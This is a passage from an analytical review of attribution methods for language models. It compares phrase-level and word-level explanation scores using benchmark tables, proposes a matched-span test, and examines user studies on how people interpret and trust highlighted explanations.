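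Amara and colleagues tested SyntaxShap by keeping the half of the words with the highest scores and measuring how much the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next words changed. Lower values in the table are better, and SyntaxShap-W is the variant that gives more weight to words near the top of the dependency tree.

| Method | Mistral 7B, Negation | Mistral 7B, Generics | Mistral 7B, ROCStories | GPT-2, Negation | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories |
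|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Feature ablation | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
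| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

On Mistral 7B, one of the two SyntaxShap variants did best on every dataset. On GPT-2, feature ablation did best on every dataset, although it replaces one word at a time without using grammar.

The Mistral results also look odd. Random scores did better than feature ablation and sampled Shapley values on all three datasets. Those two methods may be worse than guessing for this model, or masking half of a short sentence may make Mistral's output too erratic for the measure to be useful. The formula makes this harder to judge because it adds positive and negative changes in probability together. If one likely word loses 0.2 and another gains 0.2, the total is zero, although the prediction has changed considerably.

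Since SyntaxShap scores only words, these figures test how it chooses and weights coalitions, not phrases as units. The dependency tree may account for part of SyntaxShap's advantage on Mistral, but the experiment has no shuffled-tree version to show how much. The weights clearly matter, since SyntaxShap and SyntaxShap-W use the same tree but their results for Mistral differ by 0.050 on Negation and 0.036 on Generics. For comparison, SyntaxShap's lead over the best baseline on Generics is 0.051.

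MExGen is more relevant because it scores phrases. The version that Monteiro Paes and colleagues published at ACL in 2025 includes a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They removed up to 20 per cent of the tokens and measured the area under the curve, so higher values are better. The last column is PartitionSHAP, and the three before it are scoring algorithms within MExGen.

| Dataset | Model | Finest MExGen units | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
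|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | phrases | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | phrases | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | phrases | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DM | DistilBART | phrases | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DM | Flan-UL2 | phrases | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/DM | Llama-3-8B | phrases | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | words | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
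| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | words | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen did better in every row but one of the eight, Flan-UL2 on CNN/DM, and even there it was ahead for the first 5 per cent of tokens. The widest gap, 57.0 against 38.5, is on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. MExGen's finest units there were words, so phrases did not contribute to that result. On the two summarisation datasets, MExGen did use phrases, and it led by 2.2 to 5.0 points in the five rows where it did better.

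Even those five rows don't isolate the effect of phrases, because the scoring algorithms differ too. PartitionSHAP had at least as many model runs, so the budget doesn't explain the gap. But MExGen keeps most of the text in place, while PartitionSHAP hides large blocks. Even plain leave-one-out did better than PartitionSHAP in the same seven rows, so MExGen's lead doesn't require a sophisticated algorithm. The phrases may well have helped, but so may the small deletions. MExGen also scores units by deleting them, as the test does. PartitionSHAP ran with its default settings, which may not match the test as closely.

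One comparison in the same paper does hold the units fixed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave CaptumLIME, the Captum library's version of LIME, the same sentences and phrases as MExGen and at least as many model runs. They could run CaptumLIME only for DistilBART on XSUM, where C-LIME's curve was clearly higher. The improvement must therefore come from the scoring algorithm.

The likely reason is again the problem of broken text. For DistilBART, C-LIME removes at most three units at once. Standard LIME chooses the number at random, from one unit up to all of them, so in a document of 29 units it would remove 15 on average. C-LIME also drops LIME's sample weighting, so the smaller deletions may not be the only reason. Still, an explainer can keep its inputs close to normal text by removing less, whatever units it uses.

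The paper also compares C-LIME with self-explanation, again using the same units for both. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the units and asked each model to list the ones that mattered most for its own summary. For DeepSeek-V3, the largest model in the paper, C-LIME scored 12.7 on XSUM and the model's own ranking scored 10.5. The gap was smaller on CNN/DM, at 14.1 against 13.5. For Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct, with log probabilities available, the XSUM scores were 18.9 and 9.5. These results support systematic deletion over asking the model. The models are the most recent in any of these faithfulness tests, but the experiments don't vary the phrase boundaries.

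*Faithful explanation of semantic role labelling with dependency and constituency feature importance* (Tuan-Nguyen and Le, 2026) explains models that identify who did what to whom in a sentence. It measures how much a syntactic relation between two elements raises or lowers the prediction of an argument, such as the phrase that names the person acting. The method alters the model's internal representations instead of the tokens. This avoids broken sentences, but the altered representations may also be unlike any the model produced during training.

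Tuan-Nguyen and Le checked whether their scores matched the model's responses to syntactic perturbations, and found consistent patterns in biomedical and general text. They score relations, so the result doesn't show whether phrase scores are more faithful than word scores. They also built a syntax-aware model for their controlled experiments. If syntax affects that model's predictions, this is weak evidence that it affects those of a chat model that wasn't designed to use parses.

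### A test with matched spans

To isolate the effect of grammatical boundaries, a researcher would compare constituents with random spans of the same lengths, keeping the model, scoring algorithm, number of model runs and method of removing text the same.

In "The critic thought the old film was funny and warm", the five units from the parse have 2, 1, 3, 1 and 3 words. If shuffling these lengths gives 3, 1, 3, 2 and 1, the control units are "the critic thought", "the", "old film was", "funny and" and "warm". Both explanations have five units of the same sizes, so unit size gives neither an advantage. The lengths have 30 possible orders, including the one from the parse.

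The two invented classifiers show what the test could detect. The table gives the area under the curve over the first three words, with Shapley values as the scores. As in the MExGen experiments, units with the highest score per word come first, and straight lines join the points on the curve.

| Classifier | Units from the parse | Average of the other 29 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 for "funny" and 2 for "warm" | 7.5 | 7.3 |
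| Outputs 5 if either word is present | 7.5 | 5.1 |

The parse makes almost no difference for the first classifier, which doesn't combine words. For the second, the parse does much better on average than random orders because it keeps the two interchangeable words together. Some random orders also keep them together. For the first classifier, some random orders score higher than the parse because they leave "warm" as a separate unit. One sentence is therefore weak evidence, and the researcher would need to average over many sentences and random orders.

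For a short sentence, it is easy to give every grouping the same number of model runs. A ten-word sentence has 1,024 coalitions of words, so the researcher could run the model once on each and calculate the Shapley values for all 30 orders from the stored outputs. Longer sentences would require sampling, with the same number of samples for each grouping.

Besides matching lengths, the researcher should compare spans with similar numbers of nouns, verbs and adjectives, because the proportion of content words can differ. "The old film" has two content words out of three, while "film was funny and" has two out of four. The researcher should also report results for noun phrases and verb phrases separately. The attention patterns that Kim and colleagues studied matched noun phrases much more often than verb phrases, and an average over both could hide an advantage for one of them.

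The result may depend on how text is removed, so the researcher could run the test twice, once deleting units and once replacing them with fluent alternatives, as LIME-LLM does for words. If constituents did better only under deletion, the reason would probably be that deleting them leaves more grammatical sentences. Doing better under fluent replacement as well would be stronger evidence that constituent boundaries match how the model combines words.

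Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for attribution scores, although one could appear in the appendix of a paper on another subject. The comparison wouldn't need new kinds of software, since CaptumLIME and CafGa already accept user-defined units.

The closest result concerns a model's internal representations. *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (2023) uses masked language models, the family that includes BERT, to compare constituents with other spans in Penn Treebank sentences. It measures distortion, which is how much perturbing the text changes the representations. Constituents usually had lower distortion than other spans of the same length. Longer spans tended to have lower distortion whether or not they were constituents, because the perturbation affected less information. The method therefore has to correct for length.

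This makes it plausible that constituents would do somewhat better than random spans in the attribution test, at least for models like BERT. But a phrase can have a stable representation and contribute nothing to the label, as "the old film" does in the example sentence. Distortion would also be hard to measure in a chat model that returns only text, whereas the attribution test can be run without access to the model's internals.

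## Do people understand constituent scores better?

Supporters of phrase scores argue that people can understand them, but "understand" can mean three things. People may prefer one explanation to another. They may judge each part of the text to be as important as its displayed score indicates. Or they may be able to use the explanation to predict what the model will do and to correct the model when it is wrong.

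A reader can like an explanation and read its scores correctly without being able to predict how the model behaves. For example, the two invented models of "not very good" get identical scores when the units are "not" and "very good". A reader who saw those scores would have no reason to expect the models' predictions to differ on "not good".

### How a neighbour's colour changes a word's importance

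Many tools display word scores as a heat map, with darker colours for higher scores. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether people read each word's colour independently of the words beside it. They showed participants 150 Wikipedia sentences, coloured as explanations of a model that separates facts from non-facts. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

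In the first experiment the colours were random, so a word's meaning could not influence its colour. Of the 76 participants, 64 passed the attention checks. The second experiment had 36 participants and used SHAP scores for BART, a 2019 language model.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each rating from the word's own colour, its length and several other properties, then tested whether the colours of neighbouring words also affected the rating. One of their example sentences contains "headquartered in New York since its IPO". If a darker "New" makes "York" seem more important, they call this shift towards the neighbour assimilation. If a darker "since" makes "York" seem less important, they call this shift away from the neighbour contrast.

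They expected the effect to depend on whether the two words belonged together, as "New" and "York" do. They called such a pair a chunk.

| Neighbour of the rated word | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same chunk | assimilation (p = 0.038) | no clear effect (p = 0.49) |
| Left, different chunk | contrast (p = 0.002) | no clear effect (p = 0.37) |
| Right, same chunk | no clear effect (p = 0.58) | assimilation or contrast (p = 0.01) |
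| Right, different chunk | contrast (p = 0.049) | no clear effect (p = 0.06) |

With random scores, the left neighbour caused assimilation in words of medium colour. With SHAP scores, only the right neighbour in the same chunk had a significant effect, causing assimilation in pale words and contrast in words of medium colour. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random scores do not. Because the effects vary, a designer could not cancel the bias with one fixed adjustment to the colours.

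The bias also looks small. In the random experiment, the test statistic was 581 for the word's own colour and at most 1.5 for any neighbour effect. Two of the p-values are just below 0.05. Correcting for four tests per experiment would leave one significant effect in each, and in the random experiment it would not be the assimilation between words such as "New" and "York". The patterns in that experiment persisted when the researchers changed their definition of a chunk, but those checks reused the same ratings.

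The chunk effect cannot be attributed to grammar alone. Two words counted as a chunk only if they shared their smallest constituent in the parse and were also a strong collocation, meaning that they occur together unusually often. "Ice hockey" and "New Zealand" meet both conditions. Readers may treat such pairs as units because they have seen them so often.

The grammatical condition also allows pairs that are not constituents, because it only requires the two words to be directly below the same node, which can contain other words. The researchers' examples of pairs that meet it include "a retired" and "the United". By the same rule, "the old" would meet it in "the old film", although it is not a constituent there.

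The experiments reveal a fault in word-level displays, and Jacovi and colleagues question whether tools should keep using them. But no participant saw a phrase such as "New York" in a single colour. A single colour would remove any colour difference within the phrase, but its neighbours could still affect how people read it, because contrast effects also appeared between words that did not form a chunk. Phrases also vary more in length than words do. Word length affected the ratings in both experiments, so a long phrase might seem more important than its score warrants.

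### Which explanations people prefer

People in these studies most strongly preferred units they chose themselves. Boyle and colleagues asked ten people to build explanations with CafGa, their tool for grouping words by hand. Six had worked with machine learning, and none had used attribution explanations before. The participants explained a model's answers in five kinds of task, including judging reviews and combining facts from several passages.

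Four experts then compared explanations in sets of three, one each from a CafGa user, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. In each set, they chose the explanation that best informed them about the model's reasoning and whether its answer was correct.

| Task | User-made groups | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Review sentiment (Yelp) | 67% | 33% | 0% |
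| Faulty prompts | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Long articles (BARQA) | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Overall | 64% | 28% | 8% |

Four judges with ten sets each could make at most 40 choices, so PartitionSHAP's 8 per cent is about three choices, all on faulty prompts. The differences between tasks therefore rest on very few choices. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and want to repeat the study on a larger scale outside the laboratory.

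CafGa users also had an advantage over the automatic methods because the tool shows a fidelity score based on perturbation curves. Users could see a low score, regroup the words and try again, but nobody revised the MExGen or PartitionSHAP explanations this way. The score is a sensible part of the tool because it is meant to protect users from their confirmation bias, but a fairer test of the units would let the automatic methods try several groupings and keep the one with the best score.

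Boyle and colleagues attribute the HotpotQA result to the dataset's separate facts, which often appear in distinct clauses and phrases that a person can isolate. This explanation is consistent with the argument for grammatical units, but CafGa users could ignore grammar, and none of the three methods used units from a constituency parse. The methods also calculate scores differently.

Participants without machine-learning experience rated CafGa 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use but 6.3 for helping them understand the language model. Experienced participants rated it 5.0 and 5.8, respectively. Nobody tested whether either group had understood the model correctly.

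A larger survey found no clear preference about unit size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company explanations of news summaries generated by DistilBART. In one comparison, between sentence scores and scores for MExGen's mixture of sentences and phrases, neither display was significantly more popular. The displays may still differ in usefulness, because opposite preferences may have cancelled out and the survey did not test what participants could do with each display.

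Participants also judged which explanations were more faithful, but such judgements reveal little about faithfulness. They rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the areas under the two methods' perturbation curves were almost identical for this model and dataset. They also thought scores based on the similarity between summaries were more faithful than scores based on DistilBART's log probabilities, but the automated tests didn't show this advantage. A person looking at a highlighted article can't see what the model would have written without the highlighted parts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues accept that their survey measures perception.

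SelfExplain, the classifier trained with phrases from a constituency parse, also received good ratings. Rajagopal and colleagues asked 14 graduate students in computer science to judge explanations of 50 film-review sentences. The students saw the correct label and the predicted label alongside explanations from SelfExplain and two older methods, one that highlighted words and one that retrieved influential training examples.

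SelfExplain's explanations had a 32 per cent advantage in how well they seemed to justify the prediction, and a 29 per cent advantage over the best alternative in how understandable they seemed. SelfExplain also received the highest average trust rating. But it shows phrases from the training data as well as phrases from the sentence, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of either. The study also didn't compare the constituents with windows of the same length.

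### Predicting and correcting the model

Rajagopal and colleagues also asked three judges to predict SelfExplain's output for 16 sentences, with and without its explanations. SelfExplain had classified half of the sentences correctly, so a judge who simply identified each sentence's true sentiment would have predicted its output correctly only half the time. The explanations improved the judges' predictions by 22 per cent on average.

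This is better evidence of understanding than a preference, but three judges and 16 sentences allow only 48 guesses in each condition. The comparison was with no explanation, so any informative display might have helped. Phrases from the training data can also reveal the answer. A judge who sees "empty theatres" can guess that the prediction was negative without learning how the classifier treated the words of the review.

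To test HEDGE, the method that cuts a text at weak interactions, Chen and colleagues recruited nine crowdworkers to guess an LSTM's predictions on 100 film reviews. The crowdworkers saw each review and the top-scoring word or phrase from each method. They answered "positive" or "negative", or "N/A" if they could not tell.

| Method | Scored units | Guesses that matched the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | discovered phrases | 0.89 |
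| LIME | words | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | words | 0.82 |
| Sampled Shapley values | words | 0.78 |
| L-Shapley | words | 0.75 |
| C-Shapley | words | 0.73 |
| ACD | discovered phrases | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP | words | 0.56 |

The gap between HEDGE and LIME amounts to four reviews. ACD also finds phrases, yet it did worse than five of the six word methods, so using phrases does not guarantee a good result. None of the methods scored constituents or fixed windows.

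The LSTM was 87 per cent accurate, so someone who ignored the explanations and judged the sentiment of every review correctly would have matched about 87 per cent of its predictions, almost as many as the crowdworkers matched with HEDGE. For BERT, which was 97 per cent accurate, the crowdworkers matched only 75 per cent of the predictions with HEDGE. Chen and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The task mainly measures whether a highlighted phrase sounds positive or negative, and a phrase can influence BERT without sounding either way.

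Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, came closer to isolating the effect of unit size. They explained convolutional networks with DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and displayed each method's results either as single words or as windows of two to four words. A window's score was the sum of its word scores. They also included random words and random windows.

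In one task, participants saw only the three highest-scoring pieces of a text and guessed which class the network had predicted. In another, they used the evidence for and against an uncertain prediction to guess the true class. Participants' scores ranged from −1 for a confident wrong answer to 1 for a confident right one. Crowdworkers judged Amazon reviews, and graduates and postgraduate students judged scientific abstracts.

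| Pieces displayed | Predicted class, reviews | Predicted class, abstracts | True class, reviews | True class, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random windows | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LRP words | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| LRP windows | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT words | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT windows | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
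| LIME words | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

For both LRP and DeepLIFT, windows did better than words in every column. But when participants guessed the predicted class of an abstract, random windows also beat random words by 0.22, a larger improvement than for LRP or DeepLIFT, so the extra text may explain the advantage of windows in that column. The extra text is less likely to explain LRP's improvement on uncertain abstracts, from −0.06 to 0.17, because random windows barely helped there. LIME's single words were by far the most helpful for guessing the predicted class, which suggests that the scoring method mattered more than the size of the units.

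In a third task, participants had to identify the better of two networks from their highlighted texts. On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights. On abstracts that both networks had classified correctly, LRP scored 0.24 with windows and −0.01 with words.

These windows did not follow grammatical boundaries, and some participants reported marking down highlights that looked strange. The researchers give the example of a highlight at the boundary between two sentences. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend taking "syntax integrity" into account. The comments suggest that boundaries matter to readers, but the study did not measure how much, which it could have done by replacing half of the windows with constituents of the same length.

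No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made that comparison either. Recent studies of how people understand explanations have often focused on text written by language models. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared such text with highlighted words as an aid for spotting fake reviews. Participants preferred the written explanations by an average of 1.31 points for understandability and 1.22 for trust, on a scale where zero meant "about the same". These preferences don't show whether the explanations helped anyone judge the reviews correctly.

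### Readable explanations and misplaced trust

Critics worry that fluent phrases make an explanation more convincing but not more faithful. A single score for "terribly charismatic" would hide the LSTM's mistake, and a reader might trust the model more because the explanation looks sensible.

Experiments with written explanations suggest how this could happen. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added text written by a language model to seven kinds of visual explanation, including SHAP and LIME displays. On a five-point scale, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 and perceived trust by 0.26. The study concludes that trust rose because people felt they understood more. People can be wrong about how much they understand. The effect of fluent paragraphs also may not carry over to phrases in a heat map.

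Highlights can also make people worse at noticing errors. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a language model highlights the facts that support its reasoning. The highlights saved users about 15 seconds when they checked the model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions. When the answer was correct, highlights raised users' accuracy from 79 to 84 per cent. When it was wrong, highlights lowered their accuracy to 55 per cent, which is little better than guessing.

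A study of trust needs enough wrong answers. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, so is a person who accepts everything it says, and a misleading explanation has little visible effect on that person's accuracy. If the model is right only half the time, the same person's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) controls the model's accuracy for this reason. It also tests whether giving people arguments for and against an answer helps them decide how much to trust it.

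Advocates of phrases can reply that people can't check an explanation they don't understand. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants tried to work out why single words had influenced a classifier. When they failed, they ignored the highlights or invented reasons with no basis in the model's behaviour. After a language model suggested broader patterns behind the words, eight participants began to reason about those patterns. They did not accept every suggestion, and they favoured those that matched their own rules of thumb, so a readable explanation may still fail to correct a shared mistake.

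Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's results for uncertain predictions give the reply some support. When the network was wrong, participants tended to choose the wrong class with every method, even though they saw evidence against the prediction. But windows raised LRP's average score from −0.54 to −0.43 on reviews and from −0.44 to −0.26 on abstracts, and they raised DeepLIFT's scores too. In these tests, more context made people somewhat better at overruling the network, the opposite of what critics of readable explanations fear.

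Those windows were not chosen for their grammar, so constituents might help more or less.
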